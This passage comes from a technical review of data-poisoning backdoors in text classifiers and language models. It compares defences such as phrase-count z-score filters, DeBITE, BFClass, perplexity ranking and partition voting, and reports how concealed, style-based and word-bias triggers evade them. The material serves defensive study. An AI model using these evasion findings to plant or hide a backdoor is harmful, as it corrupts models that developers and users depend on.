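| OLID, syntactic | 1.2% | 24.1% | 99.9% | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| AG News, rare tokens | 0.0% | 37.6% | 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
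| AG News, sentence | 0.0% | 16.6% | 99.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| AG News, syntactic | 7.2% | 32.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 4.1% |
| QNLI, rare tokens | 0.0% | 22.4% | 100.0% | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| QNLI, sentence | 0.0% | 3.5% | 100.0% | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| QNLI, syntactic | 0.5% | 10.2% | 99.1% | 19.1% | 3.9% |

Against inserted words and sentences, the filter kept attack success to no more than one percentage point above the clean model's level, and accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. The main drawback was the amount of data discarded, mostly by Z-Tree. A defender worried only about inserted phrases can leave Z-Tree out. With Z-Token alone, rare-token attacks succeeded on 9.4% of triggered texts for SST-2 and 4.8% for QNLI.

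On AG News with syntactic triggers, the filter removed 92.8% of the poisoned samples, but the roughly 1,550 that remained, 2.3% of the filtered data, were enough for the attack to succeed as often as before. The same five researchers write in a later paper, *SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), that this kind of filtering protects only against simple attacks such as insertion.

### A cut-off for large attacks

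To use Z-Token, the defender calculates a z-score for every word in the dataset and flags words whose scores are about 18 standard deviations or more from the average. The standard deviation here is that of the z-scores themselves. If no word had any real association with a label, it would be about 1 and the cut-off would be close to z = 18. Words like "bad", which are associated with a label, increase the standard deviation and so raise the cut-off.

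At a poisoning rate of 20%, triggers easily exceed this. About 13,500 of the training samples in SST-2 were poisoned, and each of the five rare tokens appeared in roughly 8,000 of them. If the two labels were equally common, a token found in 8,000 samples, all with the same label, would have a z-score of about 90. "Silver heron ledger" has a z-score of 7.0, so the filter would let all 50 poisoned reviews through.

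Lowering the cut-off to z = 7 would catch the phrase but also flag "bad". Discarding the 480 negative reviews that contain "bad" would remove 4.8% of the honest data, and doing the same for a few dozen similar words could remove most of it. In their own experiments on SST-2 and QNLI, He and colleagues found that raising the cut-off reduced false rejections and increased false acceptances, and that both rates levelled off above 18.

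He and colleagues also tested poisoning rates down to 1%, but only with syntactic triggers. They used Z-Token, which can catch these triggers indirectly. Many of the paraphrases begin with "when" or "if", so the samples containing those words probably have mostly one label.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Poison missed | Clean samples discarded | Attack success without filter | Attack success with filter |
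|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1% | 17.1% | 18.7% | 75.6% | 38.2% |
| SST-2 | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 91.1% | 20.8% |
| SST-2 | 10% | 0.5% | 2.9% | 93.4% | 23.9% |
| SST-2 | 20% | 1.2% | 26.5% | 95.9% | 37.3% |
| QNLI | 1% | 0.4% | 20.6% | 87.1% | 4.4% |
| QNLI | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 96.1% | 5.3% |
| QNLI | 10% | 0.5% | 2.9% | 98.0% | 7.2% |
| QNLI | 20% | 0.5% | 2.9% | 99.1% | 19.6% |

Two competing filters, which look for unusual patterns in a trained model's internal representations, missed 72% and 99% of the poison in QNLI when 1% of the samples were poisoned. Z-Token did far better. However, 1% of SST-2 is more than 670 samples, over 13 times as many as in the film-review example. The false rejection rate also varies unpredictably with the poisoning rate, probably because it jumps whenever a common word crosses the cut-off.

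The best n depends on the trigger. When He and colleagues scored pairs of adjacent words instead of single words, rare-token attacks succeeded 100% of the time. The attack inserts the tokens at random positions, so their neighbours vary and no pair repeats often enough to stand out. With "silver heron ledger", single words can work less well. If "silver" also occurs in 300 honest reviews, half of them positive, its z-score is only 2.6, compared with 7.0 for "silver heron". A defender should therefore count sequences of several lengths.

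### Deleting words instead of samples

Gardner and colleagues find it unsatisfying to discard a whole text because of one suspicious word. Yan, Gupta and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, propose a defence called DeBITE that deletes suspicious words but keeps the texts. It calculates each word's z-score for every label and takes the highest. If that score is above 3, it deletes the word from all training texts, so the model can't learn anything from it.

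Yan and colleagues tested DeBITE on 6,920 sentences from SST-2 with 5% clean-label poison. The attacks used many different words, a writing style or a sentence structure as the trigger, which makes them harder to count than a fixed phrase:

| Trigger | Attack success without defence | With keyword identification | With DeBITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many words (BITE) | 66.2% | 65.3% | 56.7% |
| Sentence structure | 49.9% | 48.4% | 33.9% |
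| Writing style | 31.5% | 27.8% | 27.9% |

DeBITE reduced the success of all three attacks and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. It did better than five existing defences against the first two attacks, but most of the backdoor remained in all three cases.

In the film-review example, DeBITE would delete "heron" and "ledger" if both are rare in honest reviews. "Silver" might remain, but its labels would be only slightly one-sided. DeBITE would also delete "bad" and many other useful words. Yan and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 according to how much accuracy they were willing to lose, and the loss may differ on other data.

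### One-sided by chance

Instead of relying on automatic deletion, the defender could give a person a list of phrases to check. The list could be sorted by the share of each phrase's reviews that have its most common label, rather than by z-score. *BFClass* (Li, Mekala and colleagues, 2021) calls this share label purity. It is 100% for the trigger and 80% for "bad", so the trigger ranks higher, but many harmless rare phrases also rank at the top.

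If the two labels are equally common, a phrase that occurs in five honest reviews has the same label in all five by chance with a probability of

2 × 0.5⁵ = 6.25%

If 20,000 phrases occur in exactly five reviews each, about 1,250 of them will appear with only one label by chance. Checking these false leads at one minute per phrase would take about 21 hours. The real number of false leads is probably higher, because all five mentions of a character's name may come from reviews of the same well-liked film.

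The z-score of such a phrase also makes the coincidence seem less likely than it is, because it is based on the normal distribution, which Gardner and colleagues point out is a good approximation only for large n. If a phrase appears in five reviews and all five have the same label, the z-score gives a probability of 2.5%, but the exact probability is 6.25%. A defender who works with rare phrases should calculate the exact probability.

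### Shortening the list

A minimum count removes most of these coincidences. Among 20,000 phrases that each occur in ten reviews, about 39 would be one-sided by chance. If each occurs in 20 reviews, the expected number is 0.04. *CKBP v2* (2023), which describes a dataset for testing commonsense reasoning, uses a minimum of 20 in its check for accidental shortcuts. The check flagged 83 of 3,852 words.

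BFClass derives its minimum from the number of samples a backdoor needs. In experiments on IMDb reviews with BERT, Li and colleagues estimated that even a very rare word had to appear in about 0.15% of the training texts before the attack succeeded 90% of the time, and more common words had to appear in more. In the film-review dataset, 0.15% is 15 reviews, and "silver heron ledger" appears in 50. However, an attack that succeeds half the time may need fewer than 15 reviews and would still be dangerous. Wan and colleagues did damage with as few as five poisoned samples per task.

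BFClass also avoids listing every word by using ELECTRA, a language model trained to detect words that another model has substituted, to pick the most out-of-place word in each text. It lists the words picked often enough among texts with the same label. If a listed word appears in a text where ELECTRA did not pick it, a model trained on the poisoned data classifies the text with and without the word, and BFClass discards the text if the prediction changes. In tests with single-word triggers, each in 1% of the training texts, BFClass identified every trigger and removed more than 95% of the poisoned samples. "Silver heron ledger" might be harder to find this way because its words could fit the sentence around them.

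Even with a large minimum count, the list will include harmless phrases that really are associated with a label, such as "waste of time". The defender can remove many of these by comparing the list with a trusted reference corpus, such as film reviews from before the attacker had access. If "waste of time" already appeared mostly in negative reviews there, its association with the negative label predates the attack.

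Frequency alone may be enough to find a trigger. If honest reviewers use "silver heron ledger" once in every 100,000 reviews, a clean dataset of this size should contain it about 0.1 times, but the poisoned dataset contains it 50 times. This comparison needs no labels, so the reference corpus can be much larger than the validation sets that RONI depends on. It works poorly for phrases that have only recently become common, such as the name of a new film or product, because an old corpus does not contain them either.

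After these steps, a person has to check the remaining phrases. At one minute each, 100 phrases take less than two hours, while reading 600 randomly chosen reviews at the same pace takes ten. Showing each phrase with the reviews that contain it also helps. An auditor has no reason to object to one "silver heron ledger" in a mildly positive review, but fifty excerpts from reviews of unrelated films, all with that phrase and the same label, are much more suspicious.

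## Triggers that leave no single phrase to count, 2020 to 2026

N-gram monitoring can find "silver heron ledger" because all 50 poisoned reviews contain it. Some attacks leave no such phrase in the data, but they usually work less often or need more unusual samples, which other checks may find.

### Samples that never contain the trigger

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, turned phrases into triggers using poisoned samples that share no words with those phrases. They mixed at most 50 such samples into 67,439 sentences and shorter phrases from film reviews, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the combined set. To test the backdoor, they took 100 negative sentences and replaced the main noun phrase in each with the trigger.

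The model classified 49% of the negative sentences about "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive when the training data included 50 concealed samples, which leave out the title, and 100% when it included 50 samples that contained the title. Validation accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8% to 94.7%, so RONI would have had almost no drop in accuracy to detect.

A neural network can learn this backdoor because it shares parameters across words, but a linear classifier cannot, because training never changes the weight of a phrase that is missing from the text. A defender who monitors phrases with a linear classifier would therefore see nothing unusual about the trigger, even though the neural network trained on the same data has the backdoor. Searching the text for the trigger also finds none of the poisoned samples, so learning the phrase from a user's complaint helps much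 less than it did with "silver heron ledger".

The attack was weaker on text-generation tasks. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments, aiming to make it write negative sentences after "Apple iPhone". With 150 concealed samples, nearly 20% of its outputs were negative. They also tried to make a German-English translation model turn "iced coffee" into "hot coffee". With more than 30 samples containing the phrase, the attack succeeded every time. Concealed samples began to work only above 50 and succeeded just over 40% of the time at 150, even though they were allowed to contain "coffee". The researchers repeated the same samples to reach 150, so a defender who deleted exact duplicates would have undone much of the attack.

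Five years later, in *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used concealed samples in the pre-training of language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset prove that somebody had trained a model on it. The trigger and the response were random strings of tokens that did not occur in the training data. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough to detect the response with near certainty, and scores on standard benchmarks did not change significantly. However, Bouaziz and colleagues counted a response token as learned if it was among the model's 20 most likely predictions, which is a much weaker test than requiring the model to write it. As in the 2020 experiments, samples that contained the trigger and response worked best.

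### Reading the oddest samples first

Concealed samples are often poor English. One sample, labelled positive, includes the words "a regret in injustice is a big fat waste of time". Wallace and colleagues tried to find such texts by their perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(token))

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p(token) is the probability the language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. If the model assigns every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Garbled text has higher perplexity because its tokens are harder to predict.

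One test used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, to rank 6,970 training samples by perplexity, including the 50 poisoned ones. It left out the shorter phrases that make up most of the dataset. Averaged over three triggers, an inspector who read the 622 samples with the highest perplexity would find 18 of the 50 poisoned samples, compared with four or five if they read 622 in random order. At one minute per sample, this would take about ten hours and leave 32 poisoned samples undetected.

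The ranking did poorly partly because honest reviewers also write unusual sentences. One clean sample with high perplexity begins "appropriately cynical social commentary aside". A current language model might better distinguish elaborate sentences from meaningless ones. A label audit might also help, since a text that calls something a big fat waste of time should not be labelled positive. Wallace and colleagues did not test such an audit, and some of the samples are so garbled that auditors may not agree on a label.

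### Searching near the inputs that failed

A defender who knows the trigger and has some misclassified inputs can search for training samples that the model represents similarly to those inputs. Wallace and colleagues did this with RoBERTa's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent texts. They ranked training samples by the distance from each one's embedding to that of the nearest misclassified input, closest first.

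With this ranking, an inspector would find 42 of the 50 poisoned samples after reading 1,555 samples, or 22% of the total. Reading as many in random order would turn up about 11. But some of the other eight ranked so low that finding them could mean reading half the training data. Wallace and colleagues plotted the embeddings to see why. In a model trained without the poison, many poisoned samples were further from the triggered inputs than ordinary samples were. Training on the poison brought only some of them close.

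Influence estimates do better because they measure how a sample changes the model instead of how similar it looks. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested them on film reviews poisoned with Wallace and colleagues' method. Starting from one misclassified input, they removed 99.6% of the poison and only 0.02% of the clean data, about 13 samples. This was probably easier than defending against a phrase trigger, because each attack targeted one short review, such as "a smart, witty follow-up", and the defender started from that exact review. With a phrase trigger, the defender starts from whichever triggered input someone reports.

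### Stopping training early

Early stopping doesn't require knowing the trigger or inspecting the data. Wallace and colleagues found that the James Bond attack became more successful gradually during training, while validation accuracy rose much faster and then levelled off. They normally stopped training when validation accuracy peaked. Stopping sooner gave moderate protection but sacrificed some accuracy.

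Their curve comes from samples that did contain the film title, so it is only indirect evidence about concealed ones. A defender who doesn't know the trigger also has no good way to decide when to stop training. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, stopping early lowered validation accuracy by 4.5%.

### Sentence structures and writing styles

A trigger can also be a sentence structure or a writing style. In one common version, each poisoned sample begins with a subordinate clause, followed by a comma and a main clause, as in "If it's routine, it's not there." In another, the samples imitate biblical English or tweets.

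Word counts can catch some style triggers, because a biblical style uses words like "behold" and tweets have hashtags. Suppose an attacker poisons 346 of the 6,920 sentences in SST-2 (5%), and the poisoned sentences are all labelled positive. If 100 of them contain "behold" and no clean sentence does, the word has a z-score of about 10. Triggers based on sentence structure have a weaker effect on the counts of words such as "if" and "when". The z-score filter of He and colleagues stopped some of these attacks but not others.

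Style and structure triggers are less effective than fixed phrases when the attacker can add only a few samples. Yan and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data in four datasets without changing any labels. On SST-2, the attack succeeded on 17.0% of inputs in biblical style and 30.9% of inputs with the unusual structure. On hate speech, the rates were higher, at 55.3% and 78.3%. The attacker also has to put every input into the trigger style or structure, while anyone who mentions a film title can set off a backdoor tied to that title.

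You and Lowd (2025), in *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, tested subtler triggers that use a single feature of a style, such as old-fashioned diction. They poisoned 5% of SST-2 and asked seven native English speakers to judge the samples. In one task, the seven labelled the sentiment of the texts. In another, they looked at pages of ten clean and ten poisoned texts and picked out the ones that seemed poisoned. You and Lowd also tested CUBE, a filter that trains a model on the suspect data, looks for samples with anomalous internal representations, and removes them before retraining:

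| Trigger | Attack success without defence | Attack success with CUBE | Poisoned samples people missed | Labels people agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 95.7% | 95.2% | 22.1% | 69.2% |
| Sentence structure | 80.6% | 22.0% | 37.9% | 17.7% |
| Biblical style | 99.6% | 6.0% | 36.4% | 86.7% |
| Tweet style | 95.9% | 0.0% | 54.3% | 100% |
| Old-fashioned diction | 99.7% | 43.5% | 45.0% | 93.3% |
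| Short, choppy sentences | 99.8% | 32.0% | 64.3% | 100% |
| Informal language and slang | 97.3% | 38.9% | 64.3% | 100% |
| Conversational tone | 83.3% | 20.2% | 76.4% | 100% |

When the trigger was a single feature rather than a full biblical or tweet style, people missed more of the poison and CUBE left more of the attack in place. But a trigger can be too subtle to work. When a language model paraphrased the samples without any particular style, people missed 93.6% of them, but the attack succeeded only 10.9% of the time.

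A defender would probably miss a larger share of the poisoned texts than the seven people did. They had seen examples of poisoned texts, and half the texts on each page were poisoned. An auditor reading a random sample of the training data would not know what to look for, and only about one text in 20 would be poisoned.

A label audit should also catch most sentence-structure poison, because people agreed with only 17.7% of its supposedly correct labels, compared with 92.9% for clean data. However, the 17.7% comes from at most 20 texts, and Yan and colleagues found a label consistency of 62% for the same kind of trigger. The gap may be partly because You and Lowd favoured samples that a model trained on clean data was likely to misclassify, such as texts with the wrong label.

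This choice could also help a defender find poison with correct labels. If a clean model tends to misclassify the samples, a model that has not trained on the suspect data would give their labels a low probability, so an audit could rank them near the top. You and Lowd did not test such an audit.

CUBE's success is hard to predict. It had no effect on any of the three attacks that Yan and colleagues tried, and they suggested that it detects only samples with wrong labels. The tweet-style results contradict this, since people agreed with every label and CUBE still stopped the attack completely. CUBE also failed against the inserted sentence, although many of those labels looked wrong. Phrase counting would easily catch that trigger. If the two labels are equally common and the sentence occurs only in the 346 poisoned samples, each distinctive word sequence in it has a z-score of about 18.6.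 A defender could use both methods, but the single-feature triggers may still get past them. The seven defences that You and Lowd tested included a keyword filter, which failed, but no filter based on z-scores.

Other recent defences repair the model instead of filtering the data. BadLLM-TG, by Zhang and colleagues, uses a language model to work out the trigger. It first guesses the target label from the training samples on which the poisoned model's confidence varied most early in training. The language model then looks for a pattern in the samples with that label, adds the pattern to other texts, and revises it according to how the poisoned model responds. The defender then retrains the poisoned model on texts that contain the pattern but keep their original labels.

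Zhang and colleagues tested BadLLM-TG on three datasets with 20% of the training data poisoned. On average, it reduced attack success from 85% to 19% when the trigger was biblical style, and from 95% to 19% when it was sentence structure. ONION, a defence that removes unexpected words from the inputs, left success at 82% and 94% respectively. But for sentence structure on SST-2, BadLLM-TG also reduced clean accuracy from 90.6% to 70.3%. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the pattern can help find poisoned training samples, though a defender could search for samples that match it.

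### A small bias in many ordinary words

In BITE, an attack by Yan and colleagues, the trigger is a set of common words such as "just", "really", "even" and "film". Each appears somewhat more often than it should in training samples with the target label. One word has little effect, but several in the same input can change the model's prediction.

In long texts, this bias can be almost undetectable. Suppose "really" occurs in 2,000 of the 10,000 honest film reviews, half of them positive, and in all 50 poisoned ones. Then 1,050 of the 2,050 reviews containing the word (51.2%) are positive, and its z-score is only 0.9, compared with 7.0 for "silver heron ledger". The bias is easier to detect in SST-2, where sentences average 19 words and each word is rarer. If "really" occurs in 200 honest sentences, evenly split between the labels, and in 100 poisoned ones, its z-score is 5.8. DeBITE would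 delete it because the score is above 3, but would leave words with a weaker bias, which may be why most of the backdoor survived.

The combination of words is much more unusual than any one of them. If ten trigger words each appeared in a fifth of honest reviews, independently of the others, only about one honest review in 13,000 would contain eight or more of them. In practice the share would be higher, because long reviews contain more of every common word. A defender who knew the ten words could find poisoned reviews by counting how many of them each review contains. Without knowing them, the defender would have to consider about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten words from 1,000 common ones.

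Existing defences had little effect on BITE at a poisoning rate of 5%. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 66.2% of the time. ONION reduced this to 60.3%. STRIP and RAP, which reject inputs whose predicted label hardly changes when words are altered, reduced it to 62.9% and 63.2%.

BITE works best if the attacker knows how often each word occurs with each label in the whole training set. With 1% poison on SST-2, it succeeded 62.8% of the time with this knowledge and 32.3% when the attacker knew only the samples they were contributing. BITE samples scored 0.60 on an automatic measure of naturalness, compared with 0.79 for attacks that use biblical style as the trigger and 0.39 for those that use sentence structure. Changing more words made BITE more successful but the text less natural.

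BITE caused no overall harm for RONI to detect, since accuracy on clean inputs was 91.8% with the poison and 91.3% without it. This was true even though BITE's trigger words, unlike a rare phrase, are common in validation data and their weights affect the predictions. Influence estimates may also have trouble, since the misclassified input shares its trigger words with many unpoisoned samples.

An accurate label audit might remove about a fifth of BITE's poisoned samples, since people judged that about 78% of them still matched their labels. Removing that many would barely weaken an attack with a 5% poisoning rate, because BITE was nearly as successful at 1%.

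## Whether a planted regularity can be told from an honest one

Suppose a small festival awards its first "Copper Lantern prize" this year, and 50 of the 10,000 honest film reviews mention it. Reviewers like the films that won, so all 50 reviews are positive. The name of the prize then has a z-score of 7.0, the same as "silver heron ledger". Reviews that share a much rarer phrase sometimes agree by chance, but 50 reviews are far too many for that.

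The other checks do no better if the poison is clean-label. An audit finds correct labels on both groups of reviews, and RONI finds no harm from either because a validation set from last year contains neither phrase. If both groups are equally favourable apart from the phrase, a linear classifier gives the two phrases the same weight. A program that treats phrases as arbitrary strings therefore has no basis for flagging only one of them.

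The prize's name can work as a trigger even when nobody has tampered with the data. If someone complains that a dreadful film won the Copper Lantern prize, the model may classify the complaint as positive.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that in general nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature of the data without assumptions about the data or the attack. Classical statistics can identify bad data points because it assumes something about the good ones, for example that they follow a bell curve. No such description exists for photographs or film reviews.

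One experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, added hats to some of the cat pictures and left the labels alone. A hat in any other picture then made the model more likely to answer "cat". Cats in hats are rare but plausible, so it is unclear why a filter should reject them. A second experiment left the training data unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make the model answer "tennis ball". This example is weaker, since the altered picture really does contain a tennis ball. A better example, from earlier work, is that adding antlers to other images in CIFAR-10 makes models more likely to classify them as deer.

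These examples illustrate the problem without formally proving it unsolvable, but the problem also arises in practice. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, warns that clean models have natural vulnerabilities that a detector can mistake for planted ones.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence depends on an assumption, and that an attack can succeed by violating it. Some defences assume that poisoned samples look different inside a trained network, and others assume that the trigger is small. By contrast, *RPP* (2026) guarantees detection of a poisoned sample only if the trigger exceeds a certain size. In the film-review example, label audits assume that poisoned samples have wrong labels, RONI assumes that they do measurable harm, and n-gram monitoring assumes that they repeat a phrase that a person can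 recognise as suspicious.

Information from outside the dataset can separate the prize from the trigger. A person can look up the festival. The defender could also commission 500 new reviews from people they trust. If honest reviewers mention the prize in one review out of 200, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the new reviews would mention it, and almost certainly none would contain "silver heron ledger". This test assumes that the trusted reviewers write about the same films as everyone else.

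### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues then propose an assumption of their own, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is anything an input either has or lacks, such as a phrase. To measure its strength, they consider models trained on random subsets of the data. Let g(k) be the average output for a sample with the feature when the subset contains k other samples with it. The output can be the probability that the model gives to the sample's label. The strength is the change from one additional sample:

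s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The probability that the model gives a dirty-label review's "positive" label might rise from 5% with no other poisoned reviews to nearly 100% with all of them, an average of about 1.9 percentage points per poisoned review. If the reviews that mention the prize are enthusiastic, the model might already give them a 95% probability of being positive without the prize's name, so the name can add only 0.1 points per review on average. The strength of the effect therefore distinguishes dirty-label poison from an honest phrase that merely accompanies praise.

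It works less well for clean-label poison. A mildly positive review might start at 70%, which leaves an average rise of at most 0.6 points, and an honest phrase in equally mild reviews could be just as strong. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that an honest feature stronger than the planted one would also make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to prefer removing the planted one. This is reasonable if the aim is a model that nobody can manipulate, but the defender may have to discard honest reviews to achieve it.

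The assumption leads to a method of detection:

1. Train many models on random subsets of the training data.
2. For each training sample, fit a linear regression that predicts the models' output on it from which other samples were in the subset. The coefficients estimate how much each sample affects each other sample.
3. Search for a group whose members raise the output on one another much more than the remaining samples do.
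4. Repeat the search from many random starting points and for several group sizes. Discard the samples that appear most often in the resulting groups, and retrain.

Lin and colleagues fitted a similar regression for one misclassified input. Here the training samples serve as test inputs, and the poisoned ones already contain the trigger, so the defender doesn't have to wait for a failure. If the trigger is stronger than every other feature of the same frequency by a sufficient margin, and the regressions are accurate enough, the poisoned samples are provably the group with the highest score. Finding that group exactly is too slow, so the search in step 3 is approximate.

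Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with four dirty-label and four clean-label attacks, at poisoning rates from 1.5% to 10%. Without a defence, the models classified between 10.7% and 75.6% of triggered images correctly. After the researchers discarded the highest-scoring 10% of the training data (20% in one case), accuracy on triggered images was 83.1–85.1% in all eight tests. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

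A rival defence by Jin and colleagues, which assumes that poisoned samples don't improve accuracy on clean ones, did slightly better in six of the eight tests. It failed more badly when its assumption was wrong, with only 71.3% accuracy on triggered images in one clean-label test.

The strongest-feature assumption also failed in one test. With 5% dirty-label poison, subsets with half the data contained so many poisoned images that adding another made no difference, so the measured strength was almost zero. Using subsets with 30% of the data solved the problem. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate would have to try several subset sizes.

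Each test required training 100,000 models. At one minute per model, this would take 69 days for the film-review example. Discarding 10% of the data to catch 50 poisoned reviews would also remove at least 955 honest ones. The method works better as evidence that the assumption is useful than as a practical filter for small attacks.

### Room for a second rule

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) argues that a model can have a backdoor only if it is flexible enough to learn both the correct rule for honest inputs and the attacker's rule for triggered ones.

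Manoj and Blum measure this flexibility by memorisation capacity, which is defined using separate sets of inputs that honest data never contain. The capacity is the largest number of such sets for which, whatever label each set is given, some model of the given type produces all those labels and still agrees with the correct classifier on honest data. They prove that, when the sets are limited to those the available triggers can create, a backdoor is possible if the capacity is at least one and impossible if it is zero.

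A linear review classifier has plenty of spare capacity because it can give any weight to a phrase that no honest review contains, and film reviews could never cover all possible phrases. By contrast, Manoj and Blum describe a linear classifier whose honest data cover the whole space of possible inputs, and its spare capacity is zero.

This definition distinguishes the trigger from the prize, since only the prize occurs in honest reviews. But a defender with a mixed dataset can't apply it without already knowing which reviews are honest. Reducing the model's capacity isn't an easy solution either, because a model that can't learn from 50 poisoned reviews may also fail to learn from 50 honest ones about something rare.

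The theory also implies that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share. Manoj and Blum's bound on how many are enough for an attack depends on the complexity of the model and the desired success rate, not on the amount of clean data. If the defender collected a million honest reviews, the poisoning rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.005%, but the bound would stay the same. The proof assumes dirty-label poison and a learner that fits its training data perfectly. If the size of its weights is limited, a linear classifier may be unable to fit enough poisoned samples, and the defender can then treat the remaining training error as a warning sign. Real reviews contain honest label errors, so some training error is normal even without poison.

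Manoj and Blum also prove that, under certain conditions, a method for filtering out poison yields a method for learning a model that resists it, and vice versa. One condition is that the defender knows which changes to an input could be triggers and can train the model to withstand all of them. For reviews, those changes could not include adding any phrase at all, because adding "a waste of time" should sometimes change the label.

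All of this concerns attackers who only contribute data. An attacker who trains the model can hide a backdoor much better, as *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows for one type of network.

### Samples that look normal one by one

Many filters look for individual samples that are unlike the rest. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five of them on linear classifiers. Two measured how far a sample was from the average of its class, and a third measured its distance from its nearest neighbours. The fourth used the sample's loss, and the fifth looked for samples that did not fit the main patterns in the data. Each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of each class.

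The attacks coordinated the poisoned samples so that each one looked normal to the filters. Even with the filters in place, adding 3% more training data, all of it poisoned, raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on Enron spam and from 12% to 29% on IMDB reviews. Older attacks that weren't designed to evade the filters were ineffective against them.

Poisoned samples that are clustered together evade a nearest-neighbour filter because none of them looks isolated. They also evade a loss filter because the model is more likely to fit a group than a single odd sample. Koh and colleagues also found that a heavier penalty on large weights could make a model more vulnerable, because it made the model less able to fit the small share of poisoned samples.

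These attacks raised the error rate on ordinary inputs, so a trusted validation set would reveal the damage. Koh and colleagues also gave the attacker a lot of information, including the clean training data and the test set. Their text samples were lists of word counts that might not match any grammatical sentence, so a person might have noticed them. The experiment shows that passing individual checks on every sample is weak evidence that a dataset is clean, but given these conditions it doesn't show that a phrase-triggered backdoor would evade the same filters.

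Phrase counting has an advantage here because it looks at samples together, but honest reviewers also repeat the name of a prize.

### Outvoting the poison

A defender can also limit the harm without identifying any poisoned samples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this with a vote:

1. Divide the training data into separate parts. A fixed calculation on each sample's own content determines its part, so adding one sample can't move any others.
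2. Train one model on each part.
3. Give each new input to all the models and use the most common answer.

Each added sample affects only one model and can therefore change at most one vote. Suppose 101 models classify a scathing review that contains "silver heron ledger", and the vote is 70 to 31 for negative. Each changed vote reduces the lead by two. The number of added samples that can't change the result is therefore

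(70 − 31) / 2 = 19.5, rounded down to 19

With 19 changed votes, the result is 51 to 50 and still negative, but a 20th could make it 50 to 51. The guarantee also applies when the defender sees only the vote after training on suspect data. If that vote is 70 to 31 and the attacker added no more than 19 samples, clean data would have produced the same answer.

The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the 50 poisoned reviews. With 101 models, it could cover them only if the vote were unanimous, since 50 changed votes would then leave 51 to 50. With 501 models, a vote of 301 to 200 would be enough, but each model would train on only about 20 reviews.

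*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee applies to backdoors as long as the trigger doesn't already work on models trained without poison. For example, if the name of the Copper Lantern prize misleads most of the models by itself, the vote will be wrong without any attack.

Smaller training sets make the individual models less accurate, and eventually the vote as well. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column shows how many training samples an attacker could add or remove with at least half of the test images still classified correctly.

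| Dataset | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Samples withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples, the guarantee covers hundreds of samples with little loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, 50 models reach only 70.2% accuracy, compared with about 86% for the single networks of Khaddaj and colleagues, which had a different design. Using more than 50 models makes both accuracy and the guarantee worse.

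Better algorithms may not improve the guarantee from partition voting much. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture holds, this guarantee is within a constant factor of the best possible, provided that the models learn from as few samples as possible. Larger gains would have to come from models that need less data.

The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and use the labels in its own part of the data only for the final classification. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy to 90.9% and the number of label changes withstood to 25. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) improve on this in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* by calculating how many wrong labels it takes to change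 each model's vote, instead of assuming that one is enough. In their best case, 10 very wide networks withstood 26.5% more wrong labels than 1,000 networks did under the older calculation. Neither result covers the film-review attack, which adds new texts.

Pre-trained language models make a bigger difference, because they have already learned a lot before they are trained on the defender's data. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, divided 50,000 examples of software tool use among 500 copies of a billion-parameter language model. Each copy therefore trained on only 100 examples, about as many as each of the 101 review classifiers would get. For the median request, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the vote choose a different tool, which is almost the maximum possible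 with 500 votes. The vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. But an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 when one graphics processor ran the copies in turn.

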